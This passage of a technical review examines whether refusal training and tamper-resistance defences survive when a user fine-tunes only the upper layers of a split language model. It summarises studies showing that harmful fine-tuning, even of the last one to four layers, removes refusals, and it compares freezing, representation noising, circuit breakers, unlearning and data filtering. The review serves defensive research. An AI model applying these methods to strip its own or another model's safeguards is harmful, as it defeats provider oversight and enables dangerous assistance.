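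A jailbreak doesn't change the model's weights, so Zhao and colleagues could rely on the signal to trigger a refusal in the rest of the model. A provider in a split system could hold neurons below the cut in the same way, but whether the signal led to a refusal would depend partly on layers that the user can retrain.

### The case for freezing, and an early warning

After locating the safety layers, Li and colleagues proposed a defence called safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT), which keeps those layers fixed during fine-tuning and trains all the others. They report that it preserved much of the model's safety, kept its performance on the new task and needed less computation than training every layer.

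They tested it on ordinary instruction data and on backdoor data, which teaches a model to misbehave when a trigger appears. These are reasonable tests for a company that fine-tunes its own model and worries about side effects. Neither test involves an opponent who knows which layers are frozen and trains the others to remove refusal, as a user who holds the upper layers could.

Earlier evidence suggested that such an opponent would succeed. In 2024 Wei and colleagues used pruning and related methods to separate the parts of a model that matter for safety from those that matter for usefulness. The safety-critical parts were small, and Zong and colleagues put them at about 3% of the parameters. Even when Wei and colleagues restricted how much those parts could change, fine-tuning that took little compute broke the model's safety training.

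### A test with harmful data

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test so far, reported in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They used six open models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu-3-8B (also derived from Llama 3.1), OLMo-2 in 7B and 13B versions, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B. Their attacker fine-tunes a model on up to 100 pairs of harmful requests and answers using LoRA, a low-compute method that trains small additions to the existing weights. They repeated each attack three times with different random seeds, then usually tested the resulting model on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public benchmark.

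They scored the answers in two ways. An answer counts as a refusal if it is fluent and contains a standard phrase such as "I cannot" near the beginning. The unsafe rate is the share of answers that Llama-Guard-3-8B, a separate model, classifies as harmful. The two measures conflicted on 9,653 of 91,090 answers. In 92% of those cases, Llama-Guard rated the answer safe even though it contained no refusal phrase, so a model that has stopped refusing may still be giving harmless answers.

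When every layer could be trained, 100 examples were enough to reduce refusal rates to 6% or less in all six models. Llama-3.1-8B went from refusing 92–96% of the requests to refusing none, and its unsafe rate rose from 4–5% to 93–98% (ranges are across the three seeds).

The attacked models' hidden states still contained information that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate harmful and harmless prompts using the original model's hidden states, then applied it unchanged to the attacked model. They measured the probe's performance by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Across the six models and four depths, AUROC after the attack was between 0.75 and 0.995. A simple classifier that used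 only the words in the prompt scored about 0.84.

Safety training accounts for little of this separation. Base models with no safety training separated the same prompts almost as well, with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.94, compared with 0.95 to 0.98 for their aligned versions. Models apparently learn the distinction from ordinary text, and alignment then trains them to refuse based on it.

The attack did damage the probe by shifting all its scores up or down together, which often made the original cut-off between "harmful" and "harmless" useless. In 49 of 72 measurements, the probe's accuracy at that cut-off was 60% or lower, where guessing gives 50%. A provider in a split model should avoid this problem because the user cannot change the lower layers, so the same text always produces the same hidden states there.

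### Repairing refusal with clean hidden states

Lee and colleagues used activation patching to find where the attack had damaged the model. They ran the original and attacked models on identical text and, at one chosen layer, replaced the attacked model's hidden states with the original's for the prompt and every token of the answer. The attacked model's higher layers then processed the replacement states. If the patched model refuses, the original model's hidden states at that layer are enough to restore refusal.

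On Llama-3.1-8B, refusal rose abruptly with patching depth, from at most 5% when patching at layer 12 to 77–91% at layer 15. Lee and colleagues define the transition depth as the shallowest tested layer where patching restores at least half as many refusals as it does at the last layer. For Llama this was layer 15 in one set of attacks and about layer 17 on average in another.

The effect of the clean states depended on what they contained. States taken from a harmless prompt restored at most 10% refusal at any depth, so disturbing the attacked model isn't enough to make it refuse. States from a different harmful prompt restored about half of the refusals in the middle layers.

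This result suggests that holding layers 0 to 17 might be enough to preserve refusals in a split model. The attacker had trained all 32 layers, but the upper ones still refused as soon as they received clean hidden states from layer 15, and a provider who computes the lower layers always sends clean hidden states.

But the attack had trained those upper layers together with damaged lower ones, so no clean refusal signal reached them and they never had to override one. An attacker who can train only the upper layers would train them on clean hidden states from the start.

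### Freezing layers 0 to 17

Lee and colleagues tested whether holding those layers protects refusal by freezing layers 0 to 17 of Llama-3.1-8B and repeating the attack with 100 harmful examples, changing only the 14 layers above. Refusal fell from 92–96% to 0–1%, as if they had frozen nothing. For the other five models, they set the boundary at each model's own transition depth, and refusal ended between 0 and 3%.

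For comparison, the researchers froze the same number of layers at the top of the network and left the bottom layers trainable. The refusal rate fell to between 0 and 7%, so neither choice of frozen layers preserved refusal.

Training the weights directly, without LoRA, gave the same outcome on Llama. Freezing the safety layers that Li and colleagues had published for four other models also gave the same outcome. All four models refused at least 93% of the requests before the attack. Afterward, Llama-3-8B refused 0–1%, Llama-2-7b 0–10%, Phi-3-mini 1–5% and Gemma-2b 12–19%. Lee and colleagues could not distinguish the published band from an equally wide band higher up in the network for any of the four models.

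This doesn't contradict the original SPPFT results, which came from different training data, but it means they aren't evidence of how well SPPFT withstands a deliberate attacker.

Freezing the lower layers had a clearer effect on the unsafe rate. The rate ended at 89–92% on Llama-3.1-8B, only a little below the rate without freezing, but at 53–74% on Tulu and 23–63% on OLMo-2-13B. Across the six models, the share of answers that contained no refusal phrase but counted as safe rose from 7% to 30%. These answers were fluent, with a median length of 55 words, and two thirds of them included a legal or ethical warning. For example, when asked for a program to steal a company's data, Llama repeated the request and added that this was "highly illegal and unethical". Such an answer doesn't help a malicious user, but a count of refusal phrases doesn't include it.

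### Where the damage moves

If the layers that seemed to matter were frozen, something above them must have changed. Lee and colleagues repeated the patching on Llama-3.1-8B with the boundary between frozen and unfrozen layers at several depths.

| Frozen layers | Transition depth after the attack |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| 0 to 5 | 15 |
| 0 to 11 | 15 to 18 |
| 0 to 17 | 27 to 28 |
| 0 to 23 | 29 to 30 |
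| 0 to 27 | 30 or higher |

Freezing only the first few layers made no difference, because the usual site of the damage could still be trained. When that site was frozen too, the damage moved to much later layers. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, clean hidden states restored almost no refusals at layers 18, 21 and 24, and worked again only at layer 27 or 28.

In the last row, the 32-layer example, the provider holds layers 0 to 27 and sends clean hidden states. The attacker trains the four layers above, and the provider cannot restore the refusals with anything it computes below the cut.

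Lee and colleagues confirmed the new location by patching in the opposite direction. They took hidden states from the model they had attacked while keeping layers 0 to 17 frozen and put them into the original model at layer 28. The original model's refusal rate dropped from 93–95% to zero. Hidden states from a model fine-tuned on harmless data lowered the rate only to 78–85%.

The size of the weight changes fits this picture. As the boundary rose and fewer layers could be trained, the total change shrank to 55% of what it was without freezing, but the average change to each matrix that could still be trained grew by more than half.

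The jump was largest on Llama, where the new transition was ten or more layers above the boundary. On Qwen the gap was between four and nine layers, and on Yi it was four. Tulu and both OLMo-2 models had gaps of only two or three layers. Only Llama had the full series of boundaries, so the pattern in the table might look rather different on another model.

Refusal may be vulnerable even in the final layers because its signal runs through the whole network. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in the hidden states largely controls refusal, and Lee and colleagues reproduced this. Removing that direction at every layer cut refusal from 92–99% to 2–6%, while removing a random direction had no effect. Removing it in the final layer alone also eliminated refusal, so a user who holds only that layer could remove the signal. That test counted only refusals and did not measure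 how harmful the answers became.

### Training only the last few layers

A user in a split system would probably hold far fewer than 14 layers, so the most useful results come from attacks on the last four, two or one. All of these attacks used 100 harmful examples. Before the attack, the models in the table refused 92–100% of the requests and had unsafe rates of at most 5%.

| Model | Refusal, last 4 layers trained | Unsafe rate, last 4 | Refusal, last 2 | Unsafe rate, last 2 | Refusal, last 1 | Unsafe rate, last 1 |
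|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–1% | 70–75% | 0–1% | 63–71% | 0–3% | 45–62% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–1% | 3–28% | 1–4% | 8–20% | 0–4% | 51–61% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10–16% | 4–12% | 33–50% | 10–17% | 66–73% | 3–5% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 57–69% | 1–3% | 71–78% | 0–1% | 90–96% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1–3% | 0–2% | 6–13% | 0–3% | 7–10% | 0–3% |

Yi-1.5-9B also lost its refusals in all three cases. With two trainable layers, it refused 1–6% of the requests and had an unsafe rate of 39–64%. With one, it refused 6–11% and had an unsafe rate of 29–59%.

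The results for Llama-3.1-8B are the least reassuring for the provider. An attacker who could train only the attention weights in the last of its 32 layers still removed nearly all refusals and got answers that Llama-Guard judged harmful about half the time. With four trainable layers, that share rose to about three quarters, even though the provider would have kept the other 28 layers, including all those that the searches had linked to safety.

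Qwen2.5-14B also stopped refusing, but almost none of its answers were harmful, so whether the attack succeeded depends on whether you measure refusals or unsafe answers. The lower 44 layers may have already steered the model towards a safe reply, so that the small changes above them could alter its opening words but not its substance. Lee and colleagues don't establish this. With 16 trainable layers, Qwen's unsafe rate was 65–84%, so its safety under the shorter attacks depended on how few layers the attacker could train.

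The OLMo models held up best. With one trainable layer, OLMo-2-13B kept a refusal rate of 90–96% and gave no unsafe answers. It is unclear why it did so much better, but size alone can't be the reason, since the slightly larger Qwen model stopped refusing.

Giving users fewer layers usually helped, but Tulu's unsafe rate was higher with one trainable layer than with two or four. A provider using this evidence to choose where to cut the model would have to test its own model at that exact cut and measure both refusal and harm.

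Attacks on the bottom of the network were more damaging. When Lee and colleagues left only the lowest four layers trainable, the six models ended with refusal rates of 0–32% and unsafe rates of 50–95%. Qwen's unsafe rate was 60–74%, compared with at most 2% when only the top four layers were trainable.

This is bad for the head-body-tail split. A provider who offers it can withhold the gradients that the user needs to train the first layers. The user could still change those layers, but useful changes should be much harder to find.

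### When freezing does protect

Freezing works much better when the training data contains very few harmful examples. With five, the unrestricted attack reduced Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate to 0–5%, but with layers 0 to 17 frozen the rate stayed at 91–96%. Freezing the same number of layers at the top kept it at only 16–24%, so the location of the frozen layers mattered here. Freezing layers 0 to 17 still protected refusal at ten examples, but that protection had collapsed by twenty-five.

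How well freezing the lower layers preserves refusal varies by model. With 25 harmful examples and those layers frozen, the refusal rate was 95–98% for OLMo-2-7B, 33–60% for Qwen and 21–52% for Tulu. On Yi, freezing either end of the network worked about equally well at ten examples, so that result doesn't show that the chosen layers matter more than others.

Lee and colleagues also tested a more ordinary case, in which a customer fine-tunes a model for a legitimate task on data that accidentally includes some harmful examples. Each run on Llama-3.1-8B used 100 examples in total.

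| Harmful examples out of 100 | Refusal, all layers trainable | Refusal, layers 0 to 17 frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0–10% | 74–92% |
| 15 | 0–2% | 8–14% |
| 35 | 0–2% | 0–4% |

With layers 0 to 17 frozen, the model still learned the task nearly as well as the unrestricted one. A split could therefore be safer for honest users than giving them the whole model, because they are less likely to damage the safety training by accident when they train only the upper layers on their own documents. A higher cut leaves even less to train, so it would probably protect them at least as well. A malicious user can get around this protection by adding more harmful examples to the training data.

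Repairing the weights after an attack is less promising for a split model. Lee and colleagues took the difference between the attacked and original weights and removed its two strongest components. After short attacks, this restored refusal to 76–100% on four models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the repair recovered 99% of the original refusal rate when the attack trained only attention weights for three passes over the data. It recovered 35% when the attack also trained the feed-forward weights and ran for eight passes, and nothing when the attacker had prepared for the repair.

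A detector meant to warn when the repair would fail flagged only 3 of 14 failures. The method also requires the defender to have the altered weights. In a split system, those are on the user's machine, and the user has no reason to hand them over.

### How closely this matches a split model

Freezing the lower layers and training the rest is almost the same operation as training the user's part of a split model. Write $h_i$ for the hidden states that the provider sends for training example $i$, $y_i$ for the answer the user wants, and $g_\theta$ for the user's layers with weights $\theta$. The user adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the total error

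$$\sum_i \ell\big(g_\theta(h_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The gradient of this sum with respect to $\theta$ depends on $h_i$, $y_i$ and $\theta$. The provider's weights affect it only through $h_i$, which the user already has. Lee and colleagues had all the layers on one computer, but when they froze layers 0 to 27 and trained the four above, it did the same calculation that the user would do.

The provider sends little data. For 100 examples of 200 tokens each, it sends 20,000 hidden states, or about 164 megabytes at the sizes in the 32-layer example, and the user can reuse them in every training pass.

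A real user could do more than this attacker in several ways. With LoRA, Lee and colleagues trained only the attention weights in each open layer, although Zong and colleagues found that feed-forward weights contribute more to refusal. Even the runs that changed the weights directly left the output matrix fixed. The user in a split system holds all of these weights. They can also add layers, replace their part with a different network, or train on thousands of examples, whereas Lee and colleagues stopped at 100. The low unsafe rates for Qwen and the OLMo models therefore come from one fairly weak attack, and nobody has shown that they would stay low under a stronger one.

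Other differences make it hard to say how the results would apply to a commercial provider's model. The six models are small and have public weights, while a provider would presumably want to protect a much larger one. The six models also had ordinary safety training, without the tamper-resistance training that some researchers have developed. All the harmful examples came from a single dataset. Llama-Guard checks only whether an answer contains a harmful kind of content. That is a lower bar than whether the answer would help someone carry out a dangerous plan, so a confident but useless answer can still count as harmful.

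The largest difference is that nobody was monitoring the attacker. To get hidden states for 100 harmful examples, a user who holds only the last layers would have to send the provider 100 harmful requests and their answers as text. The provider could refuse to process them or close the account, and it would have further chances to do so when the user later sent requests to the altered model.

Screening for harmful text would still miss some cases. Lee and colleagues found that training on harmless examples written in the style of letters also lowered refusal.

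## Whether training can make safeguards survive changes to the model

The models that stopped refusing when Lee and colleagues retrained the upper layers had only ordinary safety training. Other researchers have tried to make safeguards tamper-resistant, so that they survive deliberate changes to the weights or hidden states. Nearly all of this work is designed for open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose every layer they can change.

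An attacker with the whole model can do everything a user of a split model can, so a safeguard that withstands every attack of a certain size on an open model should also withstand attacks of that size above a cut. Unfortunately, most of the results in this literature are failures, which don't necessarily carry over because the attacker may have needed the lower layers.

Whether a safeguard survives changes to the final layers depends largely on what it does to the hidden states the user's layers receive. Refusal training teaches the model to decline but leaves much useful information in those states. Some newer methods disrupt the hidden states whenever a request looks dangerous, so the later layers receive little they can use. A provider can also keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model altogether.

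### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which prepares a model for attacks by attacking it throughout training. The model first gets an ordinary safeguard, which can be fragile. Each round of training then has four steps:

1. Copy the weights and fine-tune the copy on harmful data for 64 steps, as an attacker would. This is the inner loop.
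2. Measure the damage with a "tamper-resistance loss", which is low if the safeguard survived.
3. Calculate which small change to the copy's weights would lower that loss.
4. Discard the copy and apply that change to the original weights, along with a second change that preserves performance on harmless text. This is the outer loop.

The fourth step is an approximation. An exact calculation would have to trace how each change to the original weights affects the whole simulated attack, so Tamirisa and colleagues treat the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights. The full objective is

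$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}} \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\text{attack}(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack, and the average runs over attacks with different data. $L_{\text{retain}}$ adds the prediction error on harmless text to the squared distance between the model's hidden states and those it had before this training. The two $\lambda$ values set the balance.

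The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a lot. Training the model to maximise the attacker's prediction error disrupted the first few attack steps, but the attacker then recovered. Training it for high entropy, meaning predictions spread evenly over many tokens, eventually blocked the attacker for the whole simulated run.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with questions from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Their 26 attacks on the biosecurity version ran for 500 steps by default.

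| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Biosecurity questions right, before attack | Average after 26 attacks | General knowledge, before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU, an unlearning method | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

This was a striking result in 2024, but TAR also lowered general knowledge by an average of 10.6 points across the three subjects. It was much less effective at preserving refusal. After tampering, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the same model with its ordinary safety training.

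The objective doesn't require the attacker to have the whole model. A provider could simulate attacks that train only layers 28 to 31 and let the outer loop adjust only layers 0 to 27. The simulated attacker could then change far fewer weights. None of the published tests does this, and the provider would still be preparing only for attacks it had thought of. TAR's results were less consistent against LoRA-style attacks and some learning rates outside its training range.

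### Disturbing the hidden states

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to make harmful text hard to process at every depth of the network. (Rosati also led the later study that showed how to undo convergence-rate defences.) Their method, RepNoise, minimises

$$\ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}.$$

The first term is the prediction error on harmless text. The second measures how far the hidden states for harmful text are from random Gaussian noise at each layer. The third is the prediction error on harmful answers, which training increases because the term has a minus sign.

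RepNoise did well in its original tests. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates. The undefended model's harmfulness score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74. With RepNoise, it stayed between 0.08 and 0.13, and general ability barely changed.

They then repeated the defence training with some layers frozen, to see which layers it needed to change. The attacker could still change all the layers afterwards.

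| Layers frozen while training the defence | Score after 1,000 examples | After 10,000 examples | After 1,000 examples, higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 20 to 31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Last layer only | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 10 to 20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| No defence at all | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

This is encouraging for a split model, because the defence worked about as well with the top twelve layers frozen. A provider could therefore build it entirely into the layers it keeps. The 0.67 is odd, though, because freezing only the last layer let one attack through, while freezing the last twelve did not. The numbers may vary a good deal from run to run.

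Rosati and colleagues, who introduced RepNoise, report that higher learning rates and more data could still defeat it, as could a harmful dataset unlike the one used for the defence.

Circuit breaking, from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), also changes the hidden states for harmful text, but it makes them orthogonal to the original states, meaning they have no component in the original direction. It trains small LoRA additions to do this while keeping the states for harmless text unchanged. The aim is to scramble the information that later layers would use to continue a harmful answer.

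The original work claimed high robustness even against an attacker who feeds the model arbitrary input vectors instead of words. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) made a few simple changes to that kind of attack and succeeded every time. In a split model, only a user with the head-body-tail version could try this attack.

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which *The WMDP Benchmark* introduced along with its questions, disturbs the hidden states early in the network. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) gives its objective as

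$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{hazardous}} \lVert h_\theta - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}} \lVert h_\theta - h_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2.$$

Here $h_\theta$ is a token's hidden state at one chosen layer, $u$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ sets its length, and $h_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's hidden state for the same token at that layer. The first term pushes the hidden states of all tokens in hazardous text towards the same meaningless vector, while the second keeps those of harmless text close to the original model's.

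*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes the layer where RMU acts as a free setting. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) lists settings in which RMU acts at layer 7 and trains only layers 5 to 7, far below any cut near the top of the model. The original claim was that RMU lowered scores on the hazardous questions and kept general ability in subjects such as biology and computer science. The results in the TAR table support this claim before an attack, but fine-tuning undid most of the effect.

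### Outside tests

Developers of these defences have generally reported much better results than outsiders could reproduce. According to a 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, cited in *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best defences last only several hundred when outsiders test them. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* also warns against relying too much on these methods in their current state. Lee and colleagues point out that the same thing happened earlier in research on adversarial inputs, where defences that had looked sound failed against attackers who knew about them.

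TamperBench is the broadest attempt to standardize the field's tests. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with weights published by each defence's developers.

Each model faced nine kinds of tampering:

- fine-tuning on harmless data, either of all weights or with LoRA
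- fine-tuning on harmful data, again in both forms
- multilingual fine-tuning on harmful data
- three kinds of "jailbreak-tuning", which combines harmful training data with jailbreak techniques
- an attack that changes internal vectors while the model runs and leaves the weights alone

Hossain and colleagues used a search program to try 40 combinations of settings for each pair of model and attack, about 7,500 runs in all. For each pair, they kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, an attack can produce a model that complies with every request but retains little knowledge. When they removed the limit, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18% in one case.

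They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores an answer from 0 to 1 for how far it complies and how specific and convincing it is. This is a stricter standard than Llama-Guard's because vague answers score low.

Every model scored above 0.74 under its most damaging attack, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 0.86 to 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models, but plain harmful fine-tuning was nearly as damaging. The mean scores were 0.84 for that form of jailbreak-tuning, 0.82 for full fine-tuning and 0.81 for LoRA. In smaller-scale follow-up tests, larger models were no more resistant, with Qwen3-32B scoring 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93.

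The defended versions did little better. CRL, an extension of circuit breaking, reached 0.87 in the worst case, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, the best result of the five. But before any attack, TAR scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers.

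Hossain and colleagues also trained three models themselves with each of seven defences. Four defences (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) stayed within 0.04 of the undefended average on the two models with safety or chat training. Two others ruined the Llama models' general ability without making them safe. TAR lowered the average under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and did not help the other two.

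Booster and TAR had some success against a much weaker attacker, limited to 64 training steps on data that was only 2% harmful, after their settings were tuned for this attack. Booster cut the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, and TAR cut it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full attack, every tuned version ended at 0.82 or higher.

This hardly matters for open models, since nobody can limit an attacker to 64 steps. A provider in a split system is in a better position because, although it can't limit how many training steps a user takes, it can refuse to process text that looks harmful. That limits how much harmful data the user gets hidden states for. Freezing the lower layers also protected refusal only when there were few harmful examples. It is unknown whether the two protections combined would work better than either alone.

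### What retrained upper layers could restore

TamperBench tested only whether models still refuse after attacks that could change any layer. Nobody seems to have repeated those attacks on a hardened model with its lower layers frozen, so we can only estimate how far the results apply to that case by looking at how each safeguard works.

Refusal looks like the weakest safeguard, since most ordinary models lost it when only their last few layers were retrained. Hardening might slow that retraining, but even the original TAR results show only a modest gain for refusal. The user may not have to train anything, either, because a split system sends them the model's internal representations with every token. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves can manipulate these representations with far fewer resources than fine-tuning requires, and that most work on tamper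 resistance overlooks this.

Disturbing hidden states might work considerably better as a safeguard in a split model than in an open one. An attacker with all the weights can undo RMU by retraining layers 5 to 7, the layers it changed. In the 32-layer example, the attacker can't change those layers, and layers 8 to 27 have to work from disturbed input. If the model normally looks up the facts for an answer in those middle layers, the disturbed state may never trigger the lookup, and then the facts never reach the cut. The injectivity theorem guarantees only that the hidden states still contain the prompt, not that they contain facts the provider's layers failed to add.

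This may not work so neatly. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* reports that RMU reacts strongly to keywords, so it probably leaves some hazardous requests undisturbed and spoils some harmless ones. RMU also leaves the upper layers' weights unchanged, so any hazardous facts stored there reach the user intact. The disturbance may also be superficial, since an RMU model's prediction error drops steeply almost as soon as researchers start fine-tuning it on the forbidden subject, although those experiments don't show which layers were responsible for the drop.

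A user who wants to decode disturbed states also needs examples to train on. Answers the user already knows are of little direct use, so the retrained layers would have to generalise to unknown ones. Song and Shmatikov's converter for censored image features sometimes generalised in this way and sometimes failed completely.

A researcher could settle much of this with little compute by taking a model trained with RMU, RepNoise or circuit breakers, freezing everything below layer 28, fine-tuning the rest, and measuring how much hazardous knowledge comes back.

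### Leaving the knowledge out

Filtering a fact out of the training data keeps it out of both parts of a split model, including the layers that the provider hands over. Users can't restore the fact by retraining those layers, because the model never learned it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They first had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Any training document with at least two of these terms went to a small classifier, which decided whether to remove it. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8 to 9% of the total.

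The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On biosecurity questions from *The WMDP Benchmark*, they scored at chance when they had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of hazardous-biology papers. The filtered models still resisted, and did so for more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after training. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles didn't restore the hazardous knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. An attack that directly altered the hidden states raised the filtered models' scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions but not in the stricter format. The researchers suspect the attack had taught the models tricks for guessing.

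The same fine-tuning run would be hard to hide from the provider of a split model, which would have to process some 24,000 papers on dangerous biology for a single customer. The run made two passes over the papers, so it used about 150 million distinct tokens. At 8 kilobytes per token, the hidden states would total roughly 1.2 terabytes. Computing power is no obstacle, since the run took only 17 hours on two graphics cards. O'Brien and colleagues think the bottleneck is good data, and note that producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000.

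Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, later made filtering more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole documents filtered, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. Restoring medical ability after token filtering took 13 times as many tokens as restoring it after the unlearning method RMU.

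The filtered models could still recognise medical text, though they had learned little about medicine. A linear probe separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in them as in an unfiltered model. After refusal training, the models trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refusals of other questions did not rise notably. A provider can therefore filter its training data and its own layers can still detect the topic, although the filtered models struggled to tell one branch of medicine from another.

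The newest result is from November 2026. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data and also used some of them as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting these documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical fine-tuning each model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. At one billion parameters, the counts were:

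| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with negative steps | 2.09 million |

Overcoming the new method took 20 times as much fine-tuning as overcoming filtering alone, and the method's advantage grew with model size. But all four models caught up, and 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the tokens used to train the model. On medical exam questions, the advantage over token filtering disappeared by the end of a longer attack.

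The figure of 0.10 million tokens is hard to reconcile with the 305 million that failed to break the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies used different tests, models and subjects. A model may learn to predict medical prose fairly well from its vocabulary and style, while answering expert questions requires facts. Filtering's resistance to 300 million tokens was a result on one test, so a provider shouldn't plan around it as a general figure.

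Filtering depends on imperfect labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the target text, but only 44% of what it removed was target text. Current practice also seems well behind the research. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, describes removing sexual content and personal data before training, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

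A more basic limit is that filtering training data works for knowledge but apparently not for attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues examined another group's models, which had been trained on data with toxic and generally harmful text removed, and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning. They suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a willingness to be abusive or comply with harmful requests needs no special knowledge. A provider whose policy forbids harassment or fraud therefore can't use filtering to remove a model's ability to write a threatening letter.

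### What the user can get elsewhere

Users can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that an expert could answer from memory and a non-expert could answer only with the abstract of a particular paper. Filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model prevented it from using the abstract this way, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

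This doesn't show that the model added much. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document can also read it. The concern is greater with a more capable model, which might explain the document, fill its gaps using general science and apply it to the user's situation, even if its training data didn't cover the subject. As with any prompt, an input filter can check the document only if it reaches the provider as text.

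The provider could also use supplied text to control who gets dual-use knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter this knowledge out of its model and keep it in a database that only trusted customers' sessions can search. This would work in a split system because the provider processes the prompt and can decide what goes into it.

The other source of help is open-weight models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that nobody can restrict who uses them or control their inputs and outputs, and that there are few ways to defend them. TamperBench shows that their built-in refusals offer little protection. A user who would be satisfied with an open model's help has no reason to attack a split model.

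This help counts towards $B$ in the bound from the section on mathematics, so the provider's safeguards can prevent only the harm that its model adds. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that open models lag closed ones by six to twelve months, so a leading model could add considerable harm, though open models will probably close much of the gap within a year or so. The research prototypes that split Llama, Mistral or BLOOM add none, because anyone can download the same weights.

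## What attacks on split systems show

Researchers have published attacks on split models since 2021, usually assuming that the attacker is a provider that wants to read its users' data. Much of this work has no bearing on safety policies, but some does, because a dishonest user could use the same connection to change the provider's layers during training. A user might also copy those layers and stop using the provider, which would end all enforcement at once.

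### Who attacks, and what they hold

*A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by aim: reconstructing the other party's data, inferring its labels (the right answers in its training data), inferring some other property of the data, or manipulating the model. It also separates semi-honest attackers, who follow the protocol but study the data they receive, from malicious ones, who break the protocol. By that definition, a user who saves the hidden states and secretly retrains the final layers is only semi-honest, because they still follow the protocol.

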